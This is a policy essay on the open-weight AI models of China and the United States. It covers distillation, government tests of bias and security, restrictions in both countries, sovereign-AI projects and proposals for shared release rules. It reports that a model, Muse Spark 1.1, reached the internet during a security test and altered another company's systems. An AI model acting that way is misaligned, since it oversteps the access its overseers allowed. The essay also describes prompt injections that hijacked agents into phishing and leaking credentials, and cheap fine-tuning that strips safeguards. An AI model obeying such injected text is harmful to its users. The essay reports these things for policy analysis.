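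Some of the best evidence on distillation comes from what happened when American laboratories tightened their defences against it. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that one person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. But on 23 November the company released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model of 750 billion parameters, and says that a new design lets it match models about three or four times as large. If both accounts are right, distillation saves Chinese laboratories a good deal of time, but they can still make progress without it.

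Anthropic argues that the copying threatens security because a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so dangerous abilities spread without protection. It also argues that distillation lets Chinese laboratories make up for the chips that export controls deny them. The second argument is better, because whether a model refuses dangerous requests depends mostly on whether its developer trained it to, and a developer can neglect that training with or without distillation.

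### What tests of Chinese models have found

The case for protecting users depends on how the models behave. Daniel Remler, who previously led AI policy in a State Department office, collects much of the evidence in *Red Lines* (2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The most important results come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing body.

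To test for political bias, CAISI asked each model 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in Mandarin and English. Topics ranged from the Tiananmen Square massacre to China's invasion of Vietnam in the 1970s. CAISI scored the share of Chinese Communist Party talking points in the answers. It ran the models on its own hardware, so the scores reflect the weights and not a filter in a Chinese app. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored between 1.4 and 3.6 per cent.

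| Model | Chinese-language score | English-language score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 9.3% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 (May 2025) | 25.7% | 15.9% |

The figures only partly support Remler's conclusion that the bias deepens with each new model. They show a sharp rise between two versions of R1, but the models in CAISI's next report, from December 2025, scored no higher. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 25 per cent and an Alibaba model about 14. The bias persists when a model is hosted locally, which matters a great deal for a school or a news service but much less for a company that uses the model to sort invoices.

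The security results affect more users. An AI agent reads web pages and emails as it works, and an attacker can hide instructions in them, a technique known as prompt injection. CAISI found DeepSeek's agents 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded malware and leaked login details. Remler cites another comparison, in which almost 77 per cent of attempted injections succeeded against DeepSeek-R1, compared with 27 per cent against OpenAI's o1-preview. The security company CrowdStrike found that R1 was up to 50 per cent more likely to write code with severe flaws when prompts mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. These weaknesses could come from the developer's poor security work rather than a plan made in Beijing, but users would be just as exposed.

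Remler also reports weak safeguards against misuse. DeepSeek-R1 refused harmful hacking requests less than half as often as GPT-4o or Claude Opus 4.5. On a test of harmful biology questions, refusals by Tencent's Hunyuan models fell from 98 per cent to 6 per cent between releases, and refusals by ByteDance's Doubao fell from 96 per cent to 7 per cent. Refusal rates recovered only after public benchmarks exposed the drop, which Remler takes as a sign that developers patch each model to suit the published scores. He acknowledges that fine-tuning can also strip the safeguards from American open models.

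Remler uses CyBench, a set of professional-level hacking exercises that a model must solve without guidance, to judge how much the models could help an attacker. In early 2026 the leading Chinese models managed simple security tests but needed a human for complex, multi-step attacks. Small differences in the scores mean little because they come from several testers who gave the models different tools, and better tools raise a model's score. Remler expected Chinese models to become seriously useful to attackers during 2026. In July, however, British and American government testers found K3's cyber capabilities significantly below those of other frontier models, according to Axios. Most of the results in *Red Lines* are for models at least a generation older than K3, so they are a better guide to the habits of Chinese developers than to the models a company would choose today.

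The report makes six recommendations, none of which is a ban. Remler wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each important Chinese release and to set good practice for cloud companies that host models from developers they have no reason to trust. He also proposes classified testing, cybersecurity alerts, monthly meetings with allies and regular public reports on Chinese AI.

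Remler developed the argument about hosts in August, in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. Microsoft is the only large cloud provider that has publicly claimed to have tested a Chinese model, and its documentation now makes customers responsible for evaluating such models. Remler proposes that the government write voluntary standards for resistance to hijacking, hidden backdoors and political bias, and apply them to models from every country. Large customers would begin to demand compliance, and federal contracts could later require it. He estimates that the testing would cost $60 million a year. A bank could then find out whether K3 was safe enough for a given job, which it could not learn just from knowing that the model was made in China.

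### Measures in Washington

The Trump administration considered several broader restrictions in 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*. The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would have required a licence to send them controlled American exports. It also circulated draft rules that would have used its powers over technology supply chains against Chinese open models. Security officials considered an advisory discouraging American companies from using the models. The White House considered an order that would have let companies host them only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Nobody can guarantee the security of any large language model, so the order might have worked as a ban.

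Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all four. Some of them have since left, and K3 revived the idea. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for companies whose distillation amounted to theft. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, wrote that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". One of Axios' sources said those laboratories or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open models every three to five months. This possible commercial motive is a good reason to ask for published evidence before restricting open models, though the security concerns may still be valid.

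In August the White House settled on a framework for testing powerful models before release. It is voluntary, covers closed models and explicitly does not restrict open ones after release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* described the treatment of Chinese open models as "far from resolved". The government has adopted narrower measures than those it considered in 2025.

The clearest example of a national restriction is the US ban on DeepSeek in federal civilian agencies. Texas, New York and Virginia had already restricted DeepSeek in state government in early 2025 (Inside Global Tech, *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek*, 2025). Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued the federal order in summer 2026 (reports give the date as 26 June or 24 July), and it became public in October. Agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products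 and remove those they have. An agency that wants an exception must ask 60 days in advance and give a "compelling justification" (Johnson, *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, 2026).

Mullin's reasons are mainly about data. DeepSeek stores users' information on servers in China, where the government can demand it, and users may type sensitive material into their prompts. This is a good reason to avoid DeepSeek's app, but it does not apply to an agency that runs the weights on its own machines. Yet the order, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". CAISI's hijacking results would justify covering these products better than the data argument. They would also justify looking at other Chinese models, but the order names only DeepSeek.

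The ban may reach further in practice. According to The Star's *Washington's DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026), experts expect the ban to influence software companies and cloud providers, which may not want to maintain a separate product for government customers. China's foreign ministry objected that Washington was overstretching the concept of national security (Zhang, *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*, 2026).

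The government has also restricted access to the computing power behind the models. Since 19 November, Chinese companies have needed a licence to use large numbers of advanced American chips in data centres outside China. These data centres had given them a way to use Nvidia's processors without importing them. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

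| US measure | Status | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Zhipu (Z.ai) listed since January 2025; Bessent threatened more listings in July 2026 | Denying a rival capability; protecting intellectual property |
| Financial sanctions | Bessent threatened them in July 2026 | Protecting intellectual property |
| Advisory on distillation | Agencies published it in September 2026 | Protecting intellectual property |
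| Advisory against using Chinese models | Officials considered and dropped it in 2025 | Protecting domestic users |
| Liability for hosts | White House considered and dropped it in 2025 | Protecting domestic users |
| Supply-chain restrictions | Commerce drafted and dropped them in 2025 | Protecting domestic users |
| Procurement ban | In force for DeepSeek in federal civilian agencies | Protecting domestic users, here the government itself |
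| Licences for overseas computing | In force since 19 November 2026 | Denying a rival capability |

An Entity List designation does little to keep a model out of the United States, as Zhipu's case shows. The list restricts exports to a company, and downloading a file the company has published is not an export to it. Eighteen months after the listing, Hugging Face was using a Zhipu model to investigate a break-in. A supply-chain rule could go further by forbidding American companies to host Chinese models. Remler cites as precedent the 2024 ban on the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky, which the Commerce Department based on Russia's power over the company rather than any fault in the product. But antivirus software has privileged access to its users' systems and takes regular updates from its maker, whereas a downloaded Moonshot model has no connection to the company.

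No measure in the table is designed mainly to prevent misuse by all kinds of users. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has objected that barring American businesses from using Chinese models does not stop malicious users. Ransomware gangs will ignore a ban that hospitals obey. Remler, who wants tougher action against Chinese developers, also thinks a rushed ban "is bound to fail", because it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Few criminals own the hardware to run K3, so a ban on hosting would inconvenience some of them, but they could rent the hardware from a host in another country. Chip controls may do more against misuse by delaying the next dangerous model for everyone, but only while no developer elsewhere publishes an equivalent.

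### Proposals in Beijing

China's government can act earlier, because the strongest open models come from companies under its authority. Its existing rules mostly concern the content AI produces for people in China. Generative AI must "reflect socialist core values", and developers have to register public-facing products and pass a security assessment before deployment. Officials would describe this as protecting domestic users, while Remler calls it an instrument of political control. These rules did not prevent Moonshot from publishing K3.

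Some Chinese scholars want limits on publication itself. Cheung and Wang report that Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers of control in May 2026, at a roundtable on open source held by the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court. Developers could release basic, general-purpose technology after filing with a regulator. Frontier technology of strategic value would face a security assessment and export controls. Core technology that bears on national security would in principle stay unpublished, or be shared only within a strictly controlled circle. The security assessment could catch a model that would help criminals anywhere, but the export controls and the limits on core technology would mainly keep Chinese technology from rivals.

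Huang Li, another scholar, starts from the risk of misuse. In state-funded research, Huang calls for barring publication of a model's weights if the model can help someone work out how to synthesise the components of biological or chemical weapons, or if it is useful for finding vulnerabilities in computer systems. The second criterion needs a threshold, because almost any good coding model can find some vulnerabilities, and defenders want models that can. With a sensible threshold, Huang's proposal would come closer to preventing misuse by anyone than anything Washington has adopted.

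These are scholars' proposals, and none had become law by August 2026, though there are signs of official interest. In late July an account run by the state broadcaster CCTV explained the logic of tiers to a general audience. Earlier that month Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Officials at those meetings also raised the idea of treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law, which would protect Chinese companies' intellectual property and deny it to rivals. The ministry went further in October 2026 with a draft export-control list, but Moonshot still published the weights of K3.1 Pro in November.

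Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos only to selected American organisations because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mark Witzke, who researches US-China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, expects China's balance between innovation and security to shift as open models approach Mythos's abilities. China "may make the same calculation as the US" and find such models too dangerous to release, he says in Shen (2026), *China weighs open-weight AI’s security risks against national tech innovation strategy*. A senior engineer at Zhipu took the opposite view, telling Cheung and Wang that the best models are so large that few people can run them at a scale that would threaten China, and that the one country that could, the United States, already has stronger models. That argument would be weaker if smaller models had the same abilities.

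Beijing also has a security reason to keep weights open, since Chinese ministries, banks and military units can use them offline on classified data. Chen's top tier might preserve this benefit by letting approved Chinese institutions share a model that nobody else could download. Foreign criminals, hospitals and universities would lose access, while the Chinese military might keep it. This limit would reduce misuse abroad, but it would not give other governments any say over who receives the model or any assurance about what China does with it.

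## Open models as shared infrastructure for all countries

Most countries do not train frontier models, so American and Chinese restrictions affect them mainly as customers. Their governments want to know whether a model that a ministry or hospital relies on will still be available next year, and on whose terms. They want what is usually called AI sovereignty, the ability to run and adapt AI systems without needing a foreign provider's permission. This was once a niche concern and is now a priority for many countries, according to *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's institute for international studies (FSI).

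Open-weight models can largely serve as shared infrastructure, because a country can adapt a model to its own languages and laws, run it at home and keep it if a foreign provider withdraws. That last advantage became easier to promote in June 2026, when a US order cut off access to two of Anthropic's closed models. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and marketed it as a model any business could download and run on its own hardware. On a panel that month, Saif Khan predicted that much of the world would prefer Chinese open models to American frontier ones, "at least on the margin", according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026).

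### What countries have built

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which published *Red Lines*, keeps an index of government-backed projects meant to make countries more self-reliant in AI. The index listed one project in January 2023 and 184 in 67 countries by mid-2026, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). Many of these efforts are small, and 40 per cent of the countries back only one project.

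Most projects that build a model and disclose what they started from fine-tuned a foreign open-weight model. Three-fifths of those foreign models are American, and Meta's Llama is still the most common. Alibaba's Qwen appears in projects in five countries: Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates. So Chinese models lead in downloads but not in government projects, though they were largely absent from the index before 2025.

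#### Singapore

The state-funded body AI Singapore develops SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages In One Network). SEA-LION is one of two model families in a S$70 million national programme, according to Tan's *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025* (2025). In November 2025, AI Singapore released a version based on Qwen3-32B, which Alibaba had trained on 36 trillion tokens covering 119 languages and dialects. The new version was trained on another 100 billion tokens in Southeast Asian languages, according to TechNode's *Singapore’s national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba’s Qwen* (2025). Alibaba provided technical support, while AI Singapore contributed regional datasets and evaluated the result.

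The added text came to less than a third of one per cent of what Alibaba had already used. This further training gave Singapore a model that ranked first on a Southeast Asian benchmark among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters. Training an equivalent from scratch would have cost Singapore far more.

Singapore's SEA-LION programme has kept several model suppliers, although TechNode's headline said the country was dropping Meta. GovInsider's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* lists variants based on Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Qwen and the Swiss model Apertus. If one of these families is no longer released openly, AI Singapore will already have experience with the others.

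#### Uganda

Africa has more than 2,000 living languages. The leading models handle some of the largest, such as Swahili and Yoruba, but developers prioritise the languages with the most speakers, and coverage of the rest is patchy. *Sunflower* (Akera, Ouma and colleagues, 2025) describes how Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, used Qwen 3 to build two models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. It reports that the models understand most of Uganda's languages better than any earlier system.

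A foreign company has little commercial reason to do this work for a language with a few hundred thousand speakers. Because the weights were open, Sunbird did not have to persuade such a company to do it. Compressed to four bits per weight, the larger model would take up about 16 gigabytes and fit on one high-end graphics card.

#### Rio de Janeiro

Rio's city government published its own open model two days after the American order. IplanRIO, the city's IT company, describes it in the model card *Rio 3.5 Open 397B* as a "frontier-class" model with 397 billion parameters, made by further training Qwen 3.5. tarruda relays a different account in *Rio 3.5 Open 397B GGUF*, the page for a compressed copy. Nex-AGI, which had made its own modified Qwen called Nex-N2-Pro, reported that each of Rio's weights was roughly 0.6 times the matching weight in Nex-N2-Pro plus 0.4 times the one in Qwen. tarruda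 had not verified this.

Nex-N2-Pro started from the same Qwen model, so such a blend would be Qwen plus three-fifths of the changes Nex-AGI had made to it. Little or nothing in the weights would come from training in Rio. The city could still keep the model and run it on its own terms, which is most of what sovereignty requires. But it would not have shown that it could improve a model itself, a skill it would need if others stopped releasing new ones. Anyone can check the claim, because all three sets of model files are public.

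### Whether restriction moves the risk elsewhere

Supporters of limits can reply that these benefits do not outweigh the danger of releasing powerful weights to everyone. Gomes (2026), who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, answers in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restriction may not remove the danger, because if governments restrict open models without offering a supervised alternative, people will get similar abilities in places where regulators see less.

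The argument starts from the unequal distribution of computing power. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions (clusters of data centres that rent out computing), and only 30 of those countries offer GPUs, the processors that run most AI. China and the United States together have 49 GPU regions, and the rest of the world has 52. The United States alone has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance, and China has about 15 per cent. Elsewhere, an organisation can usually either run a limited model on ordinary servers or send its data to a foreign provider.

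Gomes expects that if open models disappeared, some organisations would depend more on foreign clouds, others would turn to suppliers outside Western regulation, and some people would secretly use unapproved tools. As evidence, Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips before US authorities dismantled it. In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent said their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools.

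Both examples show that people evade restrictions, but that is not enough to support the argument. A ban that many people break may still reduce total use, and neither example concerns a ban on open weights. Gomes argues more convincingly that one country's restrictions cannot contain a model when developers elsewhere publish similar ones.

Gomes also points out that closed models can lose their safeguards. Qi and colleagues undid those of GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples through OpenAI's own service, for less than 20 cents. Keeping the weights private does not remove this risk, but it lets the provider screen the training examples, block the account and repair the service, none of which is possible once the weights are on someone else's machine.

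One supervised alternative in the paper is subsidised access to powerful models on monitored clouds, but Gomes prefers to build safeguards into chips. New chips would keep a signed record of large training runs and report regularly to an oversight authority, and a chip that missed its report would lose some of its capability. The most capable models would run only on approved machines, which would prevent unauthorised copying.

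That last rule would remove much of what makes a model open. In practice, Gomes proposes letting smaller models circulate freely and controlling the circulation of the strongest. The chip reports would also create a new dependence, since whoever received them could slow down a country's computers. To avoid leaving that power with rich countries, Gomes suggests regional authorities under bodies such as the African Union, ASEAN (the association of Southeast Asian states) and Mercosur (the South American trade bloc).

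### AI as a digital public good

In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that it is hard to stop anyone from using. Published weights come close to this, since a download in Kampala takes nothing from a user in Rio. The computing needed to run them is a private good, because two people cannot both use a chip's full capacity at once, and the chip's owner can deny anyone access.

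The United Nations and development banks use the narrower term "digital public good" for open software, data, standards and content that meet strong safeguards and advance the UN's development goals. An international body, the Digital Public Goods Alliance, certifies these goods, which helps governments find and reuse each other's systems. The UN's Global Digital Compact recognises open AI models as tools that can help societies meet their own development priorities. However, the Alliance had not certified any AI system when *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examined what certification would require.

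Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, writes in a foreword to the study that "open" describes a system's licence, while "public good" describes who benefits from it, so a freely licensed model may still be out of reach for people without data, computing or expertise. Stinckwich and colleagues therefore recommend a strategy for access to public-interest computing, training data in local languages, and investment in countries' own ability to evaluate and audit models. They also want funding to depend on regular reports of results, so that a project cannot rely on its initial certificate.

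Certifiers would also have to decide how much of a model must be open. In another foreword, Stephanie Hung and Antonio Zaballos of the Asian Development Bank warn that requiring full openness of training data and weights may make misuse easier. Requiring the data would also exclude most of the models that countries build on, because their developers have not published their training data. The proposal is therefore closer to a programme of public investment than to an argument for publishing every model, and it would need lasting funding.

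### Chips, data and the next release

Malaysia's experience shows that open weights alone do little to free a country from foreign suppliers. In 2025 the government launched what it called sovereign AI, which was DeepSeek running on Huawei chips. Sharma reports that it retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure. Malaysia could have kept DeepSeek's weights forever, but it still needed chips, and both possible suppliers had political interests in its choice.

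Sharma compares this with Ethiopia's telephone network. In 2006 the Chinese company ZTE offered Ethiopia 1.5 billion dollars in state credit to build the network, without demanding that it liberalise its economy. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years, but Ethiopia lost so much bargaining power that it split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to recover some. Huawei is now opening AI data centres as well as selling phone equipment. It launched an Arabic language model along with a cloud region in Egypt, and has promised courses for 300,000 people in Pakistan and 150,000 in sub-Saharan Africa.

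The lesson applies to American suppliers too, since many African projects depend on American clouds and grants. In January 2025 the US government introduced a rule that capped the computing power available to much of the developing world, and had withdrawn it by May. Countries can reduce these risks by building data centres, though most will still fill them with imported chips. Four-fifths of the new projects in the CNAS index in the first half of 2026 were for infrastructure.

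Local data is cheaper to obtain, and no foreign supplier can provide all of it. SEA-LION depended on regional datasets, and a model for Ugandan languages needs text or speech in those languages. Yet only 5 per cent of the new projects in the index were for data, and only one government in five backs a project with an explicit data component. CNAS found that only a handful of places, including India, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, have working programmes for all three of computing, models and data.

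#### If new versions stop coming

A downloaded model doesn't get worse, but the alternatives improve, and so do the models attackers use. AI Singapore has already moved on from Qwen3-32B. Its *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* describes a successor based on Qwen3.6-27B. If Alibaba stopped publishing models, Singapore would keep both versions but would need another base model for the next one.

*Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (CNAS, July 2026) argued that Beijing would find it increasingly hard to reconcile openness with security, because each release of a near-frontier model spreads powerful abilities beyond the government's control. In October the Chinese government proposed export controls on AI technology. Vivek Chilukuri's response, *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (CNAS), said the draft could signal a shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open weights, which would affect other countries'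 AI sovereignty. Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column, *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), judged that China was not cutting off the flow of models but was making clear that it could.

Thorbecke's reading fits the draft export rules better than the claim that Beijing is closing off access. The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Even so, a government planning a ten-year health system on Qwen now has to allow for the possibility that Beijing will refuse a licence.

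American supply is uncertain as well. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, from the newsletter consensusdrift, quotes a judgment that a recent Meta model "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing". If Meta keeps its future frontier models closed, many national projects will need a replacement for Llama. Outside the United States and China, France's Mistral comes closest to being a frontier-class open developer. Six projects in the index use its models, including ones in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland.

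Some countries train their own models from scratch to avoid this problem, and such models now make up about 40 per cent of the model projects in the index. All are far behind the frontier, and about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, but they can still be good enough for a particular job. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Switzerland's own model, Apertus, and the result translates confidential documents better than Meta's Llama Scout. An older or weaker model can meet a canton's translation needs indefinitely, but probably not the needs of a national cyber defence agency.

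#### Standards and values in the files

Zhang Huibin, the Chongqing law professor, expects Chinese standards and norms to spread with the models. *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, likewise says China presents open models as a global public good while seeking the advantage of setting standards. In Europe, the Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that uncritically adopting Chinese models would replace one dependence with another.

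This could happen in several ways, some harder to resist than others. Political bias can remain in the weights after a country downloads them, as the American tests of DeepSeek and Kimi found, and fine-tuning on local text may not remove it. A ministry that adapts Qwen to Luganda, Uganda's most widely spoken language, for use in schools should test it for bias in that language, because DeepSeek's scores differed considerably between Chinese and English. Technical habits could also play a part, since engineers who have built all their tools around one model family will be reluctant to leave it.

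Zhang also predicts the acceptance of rules about how governments should control AI, but the examples give this little support. Singapore uses Chinese, American and Swiss models together, and choosing Qwen for its grasp of Malay or Thai does not commit a government to Chinese rules on speech. Any such influence is more likely to come through organisations where governments negotiate standards.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

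China has founded such an organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Its 29 founding members signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day Moonshot announced K3, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* reports that they include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela and ten African countries. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony.

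*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the new body as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. A month before the signing, CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, said it would be a platform for cooperation on innovation and practical projects, and would answer the Global South's call to narrow the digital divide. Such practical help could be more useful than another free model to a country with few engineers and no GPU cluster.

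These are the aims of a forum and a source of assistance. None of them obliges a Chinese laboratory to publish its next model or entitles members to a copy if Beijing restricts exports. Any binding release rules the organisation later adopted would not apply to American developers unless the United States joined. The October draft is an early test of members' influence, because China could consult them before deciding which models need a licence and could promise them notice or continued access.

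### Who speaks for the other countries

The United States and China may one day agree between themselves to withhold the most dangerous model weights. Other countries would gain some protection, but they would also lose the next models they could build their own systems on.

China presents itself as a voice for the Global South, but it is also home to the largest suppliers of open models, and its interests will differ from its customers' when it wants to withhold a model. The United States has the same conflict of interest. CNAS advises Washington to become the "sovereign partner of choice" by making access to American technology more predictable and reliable, and Sharma wants it to offer open models together with affordable computing and finance. Either policy would help countries that adopt the models, but both are meant to help Washington compete with China.

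The UN has a better claim to speak for everyone, because nearly every country is a member. So far it has supported open models mostly by recognizing and studying them, and it has no frontier model to offer. Regional bodies such as the African Union could represent members with similar needs, and might also pool money for computing. But the countries do not all want the same thing. India has 11 projects in the CNAS index and could hope to replace some foreign models, while Papua New Guinea has just started its first.

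At present, other countries' main bargaining power comes from having two suppliers, the United States and China, that both want their business. Ethiopia recovered some leverage by bringing in a second vendor, and Singapore protects itself by using several model families. An agreement between Washington and Beijing to limit releases would weaken that protection, because both suppliers would withhold the same models. Other countries would then have good reason to ask for something in return, such as advance notice of restrictions, a guaranteed right to keep using weights already published, and supervised access to the withheld models.

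## The case for common release rules, whatever the country of origin

Another position is that several countries should share rules for releasing models, based on what each model can do. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon would face the same limits whether its developer was in Beijing or Seattle, and developers in either city could freely release a harmless one. Supporters disagree about whether countries can share such rules while competing over chips. The European Union has begun to enforce a law that works roughly this way.

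### An argument from shared interests

In June 2026, after Trump and Xi met in Beijing, Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper argued in The Wire China that open models were an unusually promising subject for cooperation between the two governments. Loke studies Chinese AI policy, and Casper is a computer scientist who works on safeguards. Their argument depends on four premises, some better supported than others.

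The case for common rules begins with how open models spread. The benefits and harms of an open model cross borders more easily than those of a closed one, because users need only download it. Blocking a website doesn't prevent this. Chinese models reach users around the world through Hugging Face, even though China blocks the site.

Loke and Casper also argue that both governments want open models to thrive, citing the American AI Action Plan and China's industrial strategy. Both do support open models in general, but each government wants its own country's models to spread and could be content to see the other's fail.

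Their third premise is that a serious incident would hurt both countries, because a public backlash against open models would spread across borders. They call this a "Chernobyl Moment". Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, similarly warn that a single case of misuse could end openness altogether. The harm to each country would depend largely on whom the public blamed. After an attack with a Chinese model, Washington might ban Chinese models and promote American ones more strongly.

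Finally, anyone can inspect published weights. Researchers in either country can test the other's open models without asking permission or trusting the developer, which they cannot do with closed ones. This inspection comes too late to prevent a bad release, but it would expose a government that published models it had promised to withhold.

China and the United States already look for some of the same problems. In 2025 China's internet regulator urged developers of open models to assess security flaws more carefully, and a think tank close to the government tested 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks. In the United States, CAISI ran similar tests on DeepSeek.

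Loke and Casper therefore propose a technical working group instead of a treaty. Policy and technical experts from both countries would meet regularly, with advice from leading developers, to compare their main concerns and share good practice. If those meetings went well, the group could draft common standards for high-risk open models and give the governments a place to clear up misunderstandings. Later, it might help them agree on limits for closed models too.

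Loke and Casper acknowledge that either side may be tempted to use safety standards against the other, and that Chinese officials value open models partly because they weaken the effect of American chip controls. Loke and Casper still want talks to start soon, because rules that each country writes alone will be harder to align later. On their premises, the two sides' interests overlap only narrowly, which is enough to justify a working group but not to predict that it would agree on binding limits.

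### The same tests for open and closed models

Dario Amodei supports a similar policy, though his view of China is much more adversarial. In late July 2026, when some people were accusing Anthropic of seeking to ban open models to protect its business, he wrote that the company had never advocated a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to undergo mandatory testing before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment, meaning whether a model reliably does what people intend. He also welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

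Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, so "even the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] would need to be on board". He thinks this may be possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks.

But misuse is his second concern, after the danger that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. Publishing the weights does not affect that danger, and he suggests that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret for its army and security service. He therefore also wants the United States to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, stop chip smuggling, and deter large-scale distillation. He says chip controls also help against misuse, by making it harder to train models beyond the reach of American law.

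The two halves of this programme are consistent because they address different dangers, but they may be hard to negotiate together. Elly Rostoum of the Center for European Policy Analysis argues that if a danger is serious enough to justify real caution, neither the United States nor China should try to solve it alone. Beijing would also have reason to distrust a test written by officials who openly want to slow Chinese laboratories.

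Rival countries can still cooperate on narrow problems. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) points out that American and Chinese police already work together against child pornography networks and online scam centres. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, expects cooperation on AI to last only where the common interest is clear, narrow and technical. That is a reason to keep tests of whether models could help make biological weapons separate from disputes over chips and copying.

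#### Can a test mean anything once the weights are out?

MacCarthy mainly criticizes the Trump administration's voluntary review of powerful models for leaving out open ones. He uses Meta as an example. During a security test, its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because an outside testing company had misconfigured the system, and the model altered another company's systems. In August Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason why publishing the weights should exempt 1.2 from the tests that 1.1 had to undergo.

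A common objection is that testing an open model is pointless, because users can strip out its safeguards within minutes and the result is no longer the model that passed. MacCarthy replies that closed models can lose their safeguards too, but this doesn't fully answer the objection, because a closed model's provider can still block the user.

A better answer is to test what the model can do after someone has removed its safeguards. Özcan and colleagues describe how OpenAI did this in 2025 before it published gpt-oss. OpenAI delayed the release, fine-tuned the model to carry out malicious tasks and measured how dangerous it became. It concluded that gpt-oss did not pose substantially more danger than models already available, and published it. Hundreds of versions without safeguards soon appeared, much as OpenAI had assumed in its test. But OpenAI chose both the test and the level of danger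 it would accept. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations.

#### Market access as the incentive

Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes requiring such tests. Any model, American or Chinese, would have to pass assessments for cyberattacks, biological weapons and escape from human control before it could enter the US market. Testing would continue afterwards, and a model could lose access to the market if testers found a new flaw. China could hardly object in principle, because it already requires every model offered to its public to pass a review, although that review mainly covers political content.

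Proposals differ on who should run the tests. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, wants an industry organisation under government supervision, like the one that polices American stockbrokers. The proposed Great American AI Act would have CAISI oversee approved auditors. Just Security would eventually prefer a neutral international agency whose results all governments accept, and suggests inviting China to help design it.

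The same article proposes keeping disputes over copying out of the safety tests. A company that believes a Chinese rival has stolen its technology could complain to the US International Trade Commission, which can already block imports of infringing products. Separating the two would give Beijing less reason to treat a safety test as a trade weapon. The article suggests that Anthropic is using safety for commercial advantage, and describes its policy on distillation as an indirect way to eliminate competitors. Anthropic does gain when Chinese models disappear from the market, but it would have to pass the mandatory tests too.

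Market access gives Moonshot an incentive only if it expects to earn money in the United States. Market access also has no effect on a copy on a private server abroad. MacCarthy concedes that American law cannot easily reach companies and customers overseas, so he too calls for cooperation with China.

#### When a neutral test is not neutral

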